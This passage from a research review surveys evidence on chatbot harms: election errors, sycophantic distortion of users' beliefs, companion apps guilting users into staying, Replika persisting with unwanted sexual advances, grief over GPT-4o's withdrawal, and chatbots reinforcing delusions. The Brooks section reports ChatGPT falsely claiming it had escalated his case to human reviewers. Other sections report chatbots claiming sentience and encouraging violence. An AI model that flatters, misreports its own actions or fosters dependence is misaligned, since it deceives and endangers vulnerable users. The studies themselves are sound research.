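Other tests looked for factual errors. A Forum AI study found at least one in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time.

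The tests do not all count the same thing. If an answer states ten facts and each has a 4% chance of being wrong, the answer will contain an error about a third of the time. Local rules are particularly difficult because, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, they differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. Better data should help. In an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, described in Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, those who used an AI guide built on nonpartisan data rated it accurate and unbiased, though their ratings do not prove that it was.

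A wrong polling date can keep someone from voting, but it is a mistake and would not count as manipulation under any of the three accounts. A consistent slant would be different, particularly if it varied from user to user, because no single voter could detect it. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. Outsiders have only begun to check. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections* that researchers comparing chatbots' answers to different voters say it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

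### How often ordinary conversations distort judgment

In all of these experiments, researchers staged the influence they measured. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the study used other Claude models to classify the conversations.

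The paper describes three ways a conversation with a chatbot can leave someone less able to run their own life. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, which distorts their belief. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, which distorts their value judgment. Or they might send a public comment it drafted that doesn't express their view, which distorts their action.

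It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. Of the three kinds of distortion, severe potential for distorted belief was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that would be 76,000 a day. When they included moderate cases and all three kinds, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

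The findings show little sign of a chatbot pursuing a plan. Distorted beliefs came mostly from sycophancy and rarely from outright fabrication. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. In other conversations, they asked whether a partner was "toxic" and accepted the verdict, or sent a romantic message exactly as Claude had written it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and the transcript showed signs of regret, but they stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still thought it was true.

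The potential for harm does not mean that harm occurred. A person who hears that her partner is abusive may ignore the remark, or the remark may be correct. The researchers found signs of actual distortion of belief in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of action in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some of these people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgments.

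The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the classifier also makes mistakes, and it had no information about the person's life beyond each conversation. The study shows that serious distortion occurs in conversations with Claude, but rarely. It cannot show how many people are harmed over a year of use, or how other chatbots compare.

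### Whether influence without intent can be manipulation

Sharma and colleagues define distortion by its outcome, whether or not anyone intended it, but on the traditional view manipulation requires intent. For Noggle, a manipulator tries to lead someone astray, and a language model may have no such aims. If so, a chatbot that begs a user to stay is not manipulating them, just as a parrot that has learned to say "don't go" is not. Any manipulation would come from people at the company, and showing it would require evidence that they wanted such replies.

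De Freitas and colleagues have only indirect evidence of this. Most of the apps earn more when users stay longer, and Flourish, which had no adverts or paid extras, didn't pressure users to stay. But Flourish differs from the others in many ways, and a model could also have learned clingy responses to goodbyes from the fiction in its training data.

The opposing view is that manipulation doesn't require intent. Michael Klenk has argued that manipulation is a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator wants an effect and does not care whether the influence reveals good reasons to the other person. Preference training can fit this description even when nobody involved is callous. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' methods, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most, giving no weight to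 accuracy. For the open models they tested, this made the chatbot more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods.

Lachman goes further and says every design decision carries an intent to influence behaviour. That uses "intent" too broadly, since designers often don't foresee what a trained model will do.

One worry about dropping intent is that almost anything that moves people, even a sunset, would then count as manipulation. Klenk's idea can be narrowed to things selected for their effect on people, regardless of whether that effect comes through good reasons. This excludes sunsets but may include a chatbot's replies. With this limit, the view without intent seems the better guide to what a reply does to a user. The plea to stay exploits the user's courtesy in the same way whether a product manager asked for it,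 training reinforced it or the model copied it from a novel.

Intent matters more in assigning blame, and lawmakers who want to ban manipulative AI have to decide whether a violation must be intentional. A company may not have wanted its chatbot to beg users to stay, but if it sees that the begging keeps them online and leaves it in place for that reason, the begging is intentional from then on. The evidence would be in the company's product tests and internal messages, which outsiders seldom see unless a court orders their release.

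## Emotional attachment and dependence

Many users keep returning to a chatbot without being pressured to. Some think of it as a friend or partner, and some grieve when a company changes it. Critics say companies exploit these bonds, while others reply that adults are free to value any companionship they like, including a chatbot's. Both views depend partly on whether the bond benefits the user, which researchers have begun to test.

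### Attachment, reliance and dependence

People are attached to someone when they look to that person for safety and comfort. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, seeking comfort from the other when upset, and drawing confidence from the bond in other parts of life. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four, though the last has the least evidence. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone they knew except a close family member.

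*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support. The paper calls this overreliance when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's judgment. Emotional dependence means continuing to need or seek a chatbot's company even when it does harm or is no longer enjoyable.

A widower who chats with Replika every evening and misses it when his phone breaks is attached to it and relies on it. That does him no harm if he enjoys the chats and still plays cards with his friends on Thursdays. If the chats begin to bore him but he skips the card game for them anyway, he has become dependent and is losing his friends' company.

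Nguyen and colleagues looked for overreliance and harm in 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated. They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63% of the conversations but observable harm in only 12 (10.5%). Transcripts can miss harm that happens offline, but the gap suggests that signs of overreliance alone are weak evidence of harm.

### Warmth as a dose

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the urge to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether warm chatbots can separate liking from wanting in the same way.

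They needed to vary a chatbot's warmth in measured amounts. As a language model processes text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a list of numbers that points from cold, formal replies towards ones that seek a relationship. They then added a multiple of it to the model's internal numbers:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's original state, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, says it has feelings and claims to have had personal experiences, and at λ = −1 it is distant and businesslike. Unlike a written instruction to be friendly, the vector allows fine adjustments, and users can't easily undo its effect through conversation. In a preliminary test with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

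In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a version, a type of conversation (personal or political), and a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because participants found the warm versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more engaging. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

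Each week participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, a sign of attachment that the researchers call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood. Those who had used a warm version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

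Liking and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, about λ = 0.5, and were lower at full strength, perhaps because people find a gushing chatbot off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models for relationship-seeking, and estimated that the typical 2025 release was equivalent to about λ = 0.28. Scores had been rising by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale, so chatbots seemed to be moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

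The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, though this effect shrank over the month, but they did not improve people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and the margins of error rule out a difference much larger than 0.1.

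People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so the personal conversations may have been more a missed opportunity than a harm. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the studies, which makes this comparison less reliable.

The trial's evidence of dependence is weaker than its evidence of attachment. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. But some users of the cold versions showed this pattern too. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness at parting is different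 from craving. Participants had also agreed to talk every weekday, so their persistence is weak evidence of what they would have chosen. Saying goodbye to the model at the end was optional, and 44% did so. The odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation.

### Why studies of loneliness disagree

The lack of any lasting benefit seems to contradict experiments in which chatbots eased loneliness within minutes. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes with a companion chatbot, with a human stranger, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 with the chatbot or the stranger, and rose by 5 among those who did nothing. In a larger experiment, a caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1. Most of the difference came from people feeling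 heard by the caring chatbot.

They then had 314 people chat with a companion every day for a week, and loneliness dropped by about 6 points per session. But loneliness also declined over the week, at least as fast, among people who only filled in a daily questionnaire. The chatbot relieved loneliness each day, but the relief did not build up. Measuring loneliness right after a chat will therefore show a benefit that measuring it weeks later can miss.

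*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group at the end, however, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had helped their relationships more, but they scored no better on a separate measure of social health.

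*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia experiment in which 296 first-semester students each spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did, but the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks it may have helped less because it gave its users nobody to care for in return.

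De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person, which was impossible with the chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many chances to make friends, and that chatbot companions might do more for isolated people such as the elderly. If so, the result supports pairing up university students but gives little reason to take a chatbot away from someone who is housebound.

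Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran another large trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but everyone used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

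The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked longer. The effects of the assigned conditions were mixed. At equal usage, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. This doesn't fit the idea that intimacy simply increases dependence, although a daily prompt about gratitude may be less absorbing than what people would choose to confide.

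All of these trials tested light use. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged just over five minutes a day, and those in the British trial spent at most about three and a half hours with the model in total. Some Replika users reach that total in a day or two. Researchers have had to study heavy, long-term use by following people who chose it themselves.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Folk and Dunn (2026), surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. People who felt more isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who increased this use later felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, only the first link appeared. The order of events makes it less likely that loneliness explains everything, but a common cause is still possible, such as a divorce that first sends someone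 to a chatbot and later makes them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

Heavy users may also lose time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. Less time with people accounted for about 0.02 standard deviations of the difference in well-being, which is a tiny amount. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't show whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or people turned to chatbots because they already saw less of their friends.

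Averages may hide differences between users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users. Heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they had come for companionship, while people who found their use meaningful did well. This is again a correlation, but it casts some doubt on the hope that AI companions help isolated people most.

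The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. A caring chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. No trial here shows that weeks of light use leave people less lonely than an ordinary alternative would, and none shows serious harm. Heavy use by isolated people looks more worrying, but the evidence for that is only correlational. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn compares chatbots to chips, which are fine for someone who is starving but don't replace a meal. She also found that people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it, so some uses of chatbots bring people together.

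### Unwanted advances from Replika

A bond can also go wrong when the chatbot does something the user never wanted. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews of Replika from Google's app store, posted from 2017 to 2023. After removing very short, very long and positive reviews, they had a language model search the remaining 35,105 for complaints of sexual harassment. The model flagged 1,040 reviews, and human readers confirmed 800 of them.

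Of the 800 complaints, 177 were about the chatbot persisting with behaviour users considered inappropriate. Another 106 were about unwanted requests for photos or unwanted pictures from the chatbot, and 93 were about sexual enticement as a sales tactic. The advances continued after users said "no" or "please stop", and even when they had set the relationship to sibling or mentor, according to Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*.

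The complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but this figure does not measure the share of users affected. Most users never write a review, angry users may be more likely to write one, and the search probably missed some complaints. Nobody checked the reviews against chat logs. Afsaneh Razi, one of the researchers, thinks the company probably trained the chatbot on users' conversations without screening out harmful ones. That would explain how the chatbot learned to flirt from users who enjoyed it and then flirted with others who had asked for a friend, but the reviews cannot confirm this.

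Replika's erotic role-play feature distressed some users, but others enjoyed it, and many of them mourned when Replika removed it in 2023. De Freitas describes research on Reddit posts that found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health after the change, especially among people who referred to their companion as a partner.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

General assistants can inspire similar grief. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that one student told OpenAI's chief executive the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. In early 2026 it announced that access to GPT-4o through its programming interface would end in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

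Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest, which went by the name #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many objected to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how some committed users felt, not how common the feeling was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes a larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts, about one in ten of which concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

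*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 changes on 19 chatbot platforms, from new restrictions to complete shutdowns. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards in the platforms' Reddit communities. The rise tended to be larger when a change removed more of what sustained users' relationships with the chatbot, or when the company did little to help them through it. Except for shutdowns and loss of access, the study included only changes that had provoked a documented backlash, so the typical update probably causes less distress. The paper also cites an experiment in which warning people before ending a conversation with an AI character reduced their sense of loss.

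### Whether the bonds are exploitative

Whether a companion chatbot company exploits its users depends on how it uses their attachment. To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, and a seller can do that while giving them something they value, as when a shopkeeper triples the price of bottled water after a flood. The fact that users like companion chatbots is therefore not a full defence of them. Making money from lonely people is not enough to show exploitation either, since dance schools and therapists also do so.

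On this view, the Replika complaints, if accurate, support the charge of exploitation well. People had come for a friend, the chatbot ignored their refusals, and some felt it was using sex to sell them a subscription. Trying to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye is open to the same objection, because it turns their affection into more time on the app.

Warmth alone is harder to judge. The British trial found that it increased attachment without making the chatbot more helpful or its users healthier. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's ratings of brief conversations, in which warmth is most appealing. A company could therefore build a chatbot that fosters attachment without intending to. As with pleas to stay, the case against the company is stronger if it learns of the effect and keeps it.

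Companies seem able to influence how much a chatbot encourages attachment. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), an AI played users who grew steadily more attached and dependent over up to 12 turns. Six of eight models encouraged attachment and dependence significantly more with these users than with ordinary ones. Models from the same company behaved much alike, while models from different companies differed more, which suggests that training choices matter. A second AI judge's ratings often differed from the first's on the size and even the direction of the effects, but both sets of ratings ranked the models in the same order.

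The best reply to the critics is that adults form many attachments with no measurable health benefit, such as to football clubs or soap operas, and nobody asks for a trial before allowing them. The grief over losing GPT-4o shows that taking a companion away can hurt people too. But it doesn't show whether the bond was good for them, since people might protest the loss of a harmful habit as loudly as the loss of a friend. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who regards such attachment as a safety problem in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement.

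Choice is also a weaker defence if using the product creates the desire for it. In the British trial, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100 compared with a cold one, while a single conversation had no clear effect. The increase was modest, and friendships and hobbies also make people want more of them. The finding gives companies a reason to let users turn the warmth down, to respect a refusal and to give notice before they change or withdraw a companion, but it does not justify overriding an adult who knows what the chatbot is and is still glad of its company.

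## Reinforcing delusions

Some users who grow attached to a chatbot come to believe that it is conscious and loves them back. Others become convinced, over weeks of conversation, that they have overturned physics or that a god has given them a mission. Critics say chatbots help build these beliefs. The main alternative explanation is that these people would have become deluded anyway, and that the chatbot only supplied the subject matter, as radio and television did for earlier generations.

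### Delusion and psychosis

The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, defines a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. Psychosis is a broader term that can also involve hallucinations, disorganised speech or behaviour, loss of emotion and motivation, and a sense that an outside force controls one's thoughts.

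Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, compare these symptoms with the cases that journalists and doctors have described. Delusions are by far the most common feature in those cases, while hallucinations are rare and incoherent speech is not prominent. Some users let the chatbot make their decisions and welcomed this, whereas patients with delusions of control usually experience the control as an intrusion.

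This is one reason why some researchers prefer "AI delusions" or "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis". The popular label also implies that the chatbot caused the illness, which nobody has established, and people already use it loosely for mania and emotional dependence. Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis" and see some advantages in a recognised name. Doctors might then ask new patients about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs.

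"Delusion" is not a perfect word either. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations with people who had been through such episodes, and calls for clearer terms than "delusion" or "psychosis". If a man believes for three weeks that he has made a great discovery, but drops the idea when a mathematician explains the error, his belief was false but perhaps not fixed, as a delusion is.

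### The feedback loop

Most reported cases begin with everyday use. Suppose a woman getting help with a spreadsheet mentions that she keeps noticing the time 11:11. The chatbot replies that this shows an unusually perceptive mind. She asks what the pattern means, and it offers a theory of hidden messages, complete with a name and three principles. When her brother laughs at the theory, the chatbot tells her he isn't ready to understand it. She starts avoiding him and talks to the chatbot until three in the morning.

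In the proposed loop, a user brings an odd idea to a chatbot, which validates it and elaborates on it. The user then becomes more isolated and chats for longer, which produces more odd ideas. Sycophancy explains the validation. The elaboration comes from a language model's ability to continue almost any text plausibly, and late in a long chat, most of that text is about the user's idea. Researchers compare this to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person comes to share another's delusion.

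Real cases contain each of these steps, though not always in that order. Moore and colleagues studied a user who showed a chatbot articles contradicting the user's belief that it was sentient. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. A chatbot advised him to cut ties with his family and take more ketamine, and he did both. Ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality, so it is hard to say how much the conversation contributed.

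### Allan Brooks and the false report

In one of the best documented cases, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's grandiose beliefs for nearly a month in the spring of 2025. Brooks gave his transcripts, more than a million words long, to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet's security. It also treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. Brooks later complained to OpenAI that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to contact the National Security Agency.

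When Brooks realised that none of this was true, he told ChatGPT the matter needed to be reported to OpenAI. It answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". He asked whether that was true, and it said his distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had raised another manually. When he asked about progress a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

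OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot request a human review or see whether any automatic system has flagged a conversation. ChatGPT had made up the report much as it had made up the discoveries, by continuing the story in the direction of Brooks's messages. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the episode. After some automated messages, an employee explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. When he protested, he received a general message about the mistakes chatbots make.

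The transcripts are strong evidence of what ChatGPT told Brooks, including the false promise, but they cannot show what he would have come to believe if its replies had been sceptical from the start.

### The Soelberg case

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Representatives of both estates have sued OpenAI. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. They say it also called him a "warrior with divine purpose", told him his love had given it a soul, and eventually convinced him that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

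OpenAI responded to the suit filed on behalf of Soelberg's estate by asking the federal court to dismiss or pause it, because a similar suit was already before a California state court. In this procedural request, OpenAI did not answer the allegations. A judge refused the request in April 2026, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

The complaint also describes the man's earlier troubles, including a divorce and alcohol abuse, and says he was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him. This history makes it harder to know what he would have done without the chatbot. But if the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT reinforced a frightened man's belief that the woman he later killed was his enemy, which is dangerous whether or not the belief began with the chatbot.

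### What the chat logs of 19 users contain

Moore and colleagues' study of 19 users is the most detailed look so far at how such conversations unfold. Many came from a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them, and others had appeared in news stories. Nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and a similar number had long discussions about whether the chatbot was sentient. One user died by suicide while messaging.

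The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a message might do, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. There were too many messages to read (391,562), so the researchers gave a language model each code's definition, the message and some of the preceding conversation. The model scored the match from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores above a cut-off.

To check the model, people coded 560 messages. The model's labels agreed with their majority verdict 77.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Agreement among the people was only slightly higher, at 0.61 on a similar measure. The model rarely missed a behaviour, but people rejected 116 of the 299 matches it found, so many of the study's counts are probably too high.

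On average across the users, 21.2% of chatbot messages claimed or implied that the chatbot had feelings or consciousness. This count is among the more reliable ones, since people confirmed 13 of the 14 matches they checked.

Other figures need more explanation:

- **Sycophancy.** More than 70% of chatbot messages showed at least one sycophantic behaviour. This includes plain encouragement, which alone appeared in about 65%. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%, but people confirmed only 4 of 13 such matches.
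- **Romantic interest.** All 19 logs contained at least one message expressing romantic interest. The paper also gives a figure of 15 users, which matches the number who sent at least five such messages.
- **Encouragement of violence.** Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The published summary reports that the chatbot encouraged them in 33.3% of these cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. The preprint's text gives 17% for encouragement in one place, apparently confusing the two.

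The violence figures are the least reliable. When people checked 10 of the messages the model had marked as facilitating violence, they confirmed only 3, and only two users had expressed violent thoughts five times or more. Still, some cases are clear. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

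Talk of romance or sentience was strongly linked to longer conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After a claim of sentience, it was more than 50% longer. These figures don't show whether such messages prolong conversations or become more likely in long ones, because a message halfway through a longer conversation always has more messages after it. There is better evidence that the chatbot returned users' affection. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

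The sample is self-selected and has no comparison group. Chatbots also encourage users in many harmless conversations, so finding encouragement in delusional ones reveals little about whether it reinforces delusions. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others. Two of the 19 volunteers also supplied nearly half the messages, so the totals disproportionately reflect their conversations.

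### Who keeps a delusion going

The order of messages offers a clue to whether the chatbot influenced these users or merely echoed them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 users' logs to test whether delusional messages from the chatbot help predict later ones from the user, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. In their model, the log-odds that a speaker's next message endorses a delusion are

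α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

Here α is the speaker's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the other party's delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the speaker's own. Each delusional message increases the corresponding z, which then decays from turn to turn. The β values set how strongly each influence acts.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
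|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User's earlier messages on user | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but their influence faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages influenced it most over time, which makes sense for a program that generates each reply from the conversation so far. If this is right, making a chatbot less eager to agree would not be enough. It would also have to be able to abandon a delusional story it had already helped to write.

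Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the statistical model fit the chat logs significantly worse. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots only echo their users, but it does not prove that chatbots influence users. When a conversation turns from a cosmic mission to dinner, both parties stop making delusional claims, and they resume when it turns back. Some of this shared change could appear in the model as influence. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors could explain the pattern, and that the decisive experiment, trying to induce delusions in people, would be unethical.

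### Whether a rational user can be misled

To test whether only careless or already ill people could fall into such a spiral, Chandra and colleagues simulated users who reason perfectly from the evidence they get. In their model, a user starts out 50% confident that a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, most likely the one she currently favours. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one.

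An impartial chatbot chooses what to report at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies, π, from 0 to 1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

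A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds on a claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each piece of evidence supporting it. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she therefore needs 12 more pieces of evidence for it than for the truth, since 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of her reaching that point is at most (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. But a sycophantic chatbot responds to a few early doubts with evidence that supports them, which leads her to voice more. Even at π = 0.1, the risk was higher than with an impartial chatbot, and at π = 1 half of the users ended up sure of the falsehood.

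Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the risk without eliminating it. In 64% of rounds, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports the false view, and the chatbot can choose that one. Warning users also helped: a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and kept estimating how sycophantic it was, spiralled much less often. Very frequent flattery even became less dangerous because she noticed it. Yet the risk stayed above the level for an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Combining the two measures still left some risk, and selective truths misled warned users more effectively than inventions because they were harder to detect. Brooks and Torres both carried on after coming to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

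The model shows that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, but it leaves out much that protects people. The simulated user has nobody else to ask and no other source of news. Real chatbots also tend to give several points on both sides. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, three-minute chats with an ordinary, slanted chatbot brought people's views closer together, whereas the model predicts that sycophancy will drive them apart. The simulation also concerns confident false beliefs rather than clinical delusions, since an ideally rational user would change her mind if given good contrary evidence. It may therefore explain how delusions begin better than why they persist.

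### How newer models respond to delusional users

Early tests relied on invented conversations. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues introduced *Psychosis-bench*, which used 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each. They reported that all the models they tested reinforced delusions to some degree and, on average, offered help or a safety warning in only about 40% of the turns that called for one.

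In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead. They took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from 18 of the users in the earlier study. At each user message, they gave a newer model the conversation up to that point and had another language model judge its reply. In the excerpts chosen for delusional content, such as claims of sentience or support for a false belief, 86.2% of the original replies contained it, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies.

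Part of that drop is misleading. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers reran it on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50.3%. They had picked the excerpts because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt was likely to look better. The rerun also lacked the memory and system instructions that may have shaped the originals. Comparing 50.3% with 15.6% is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

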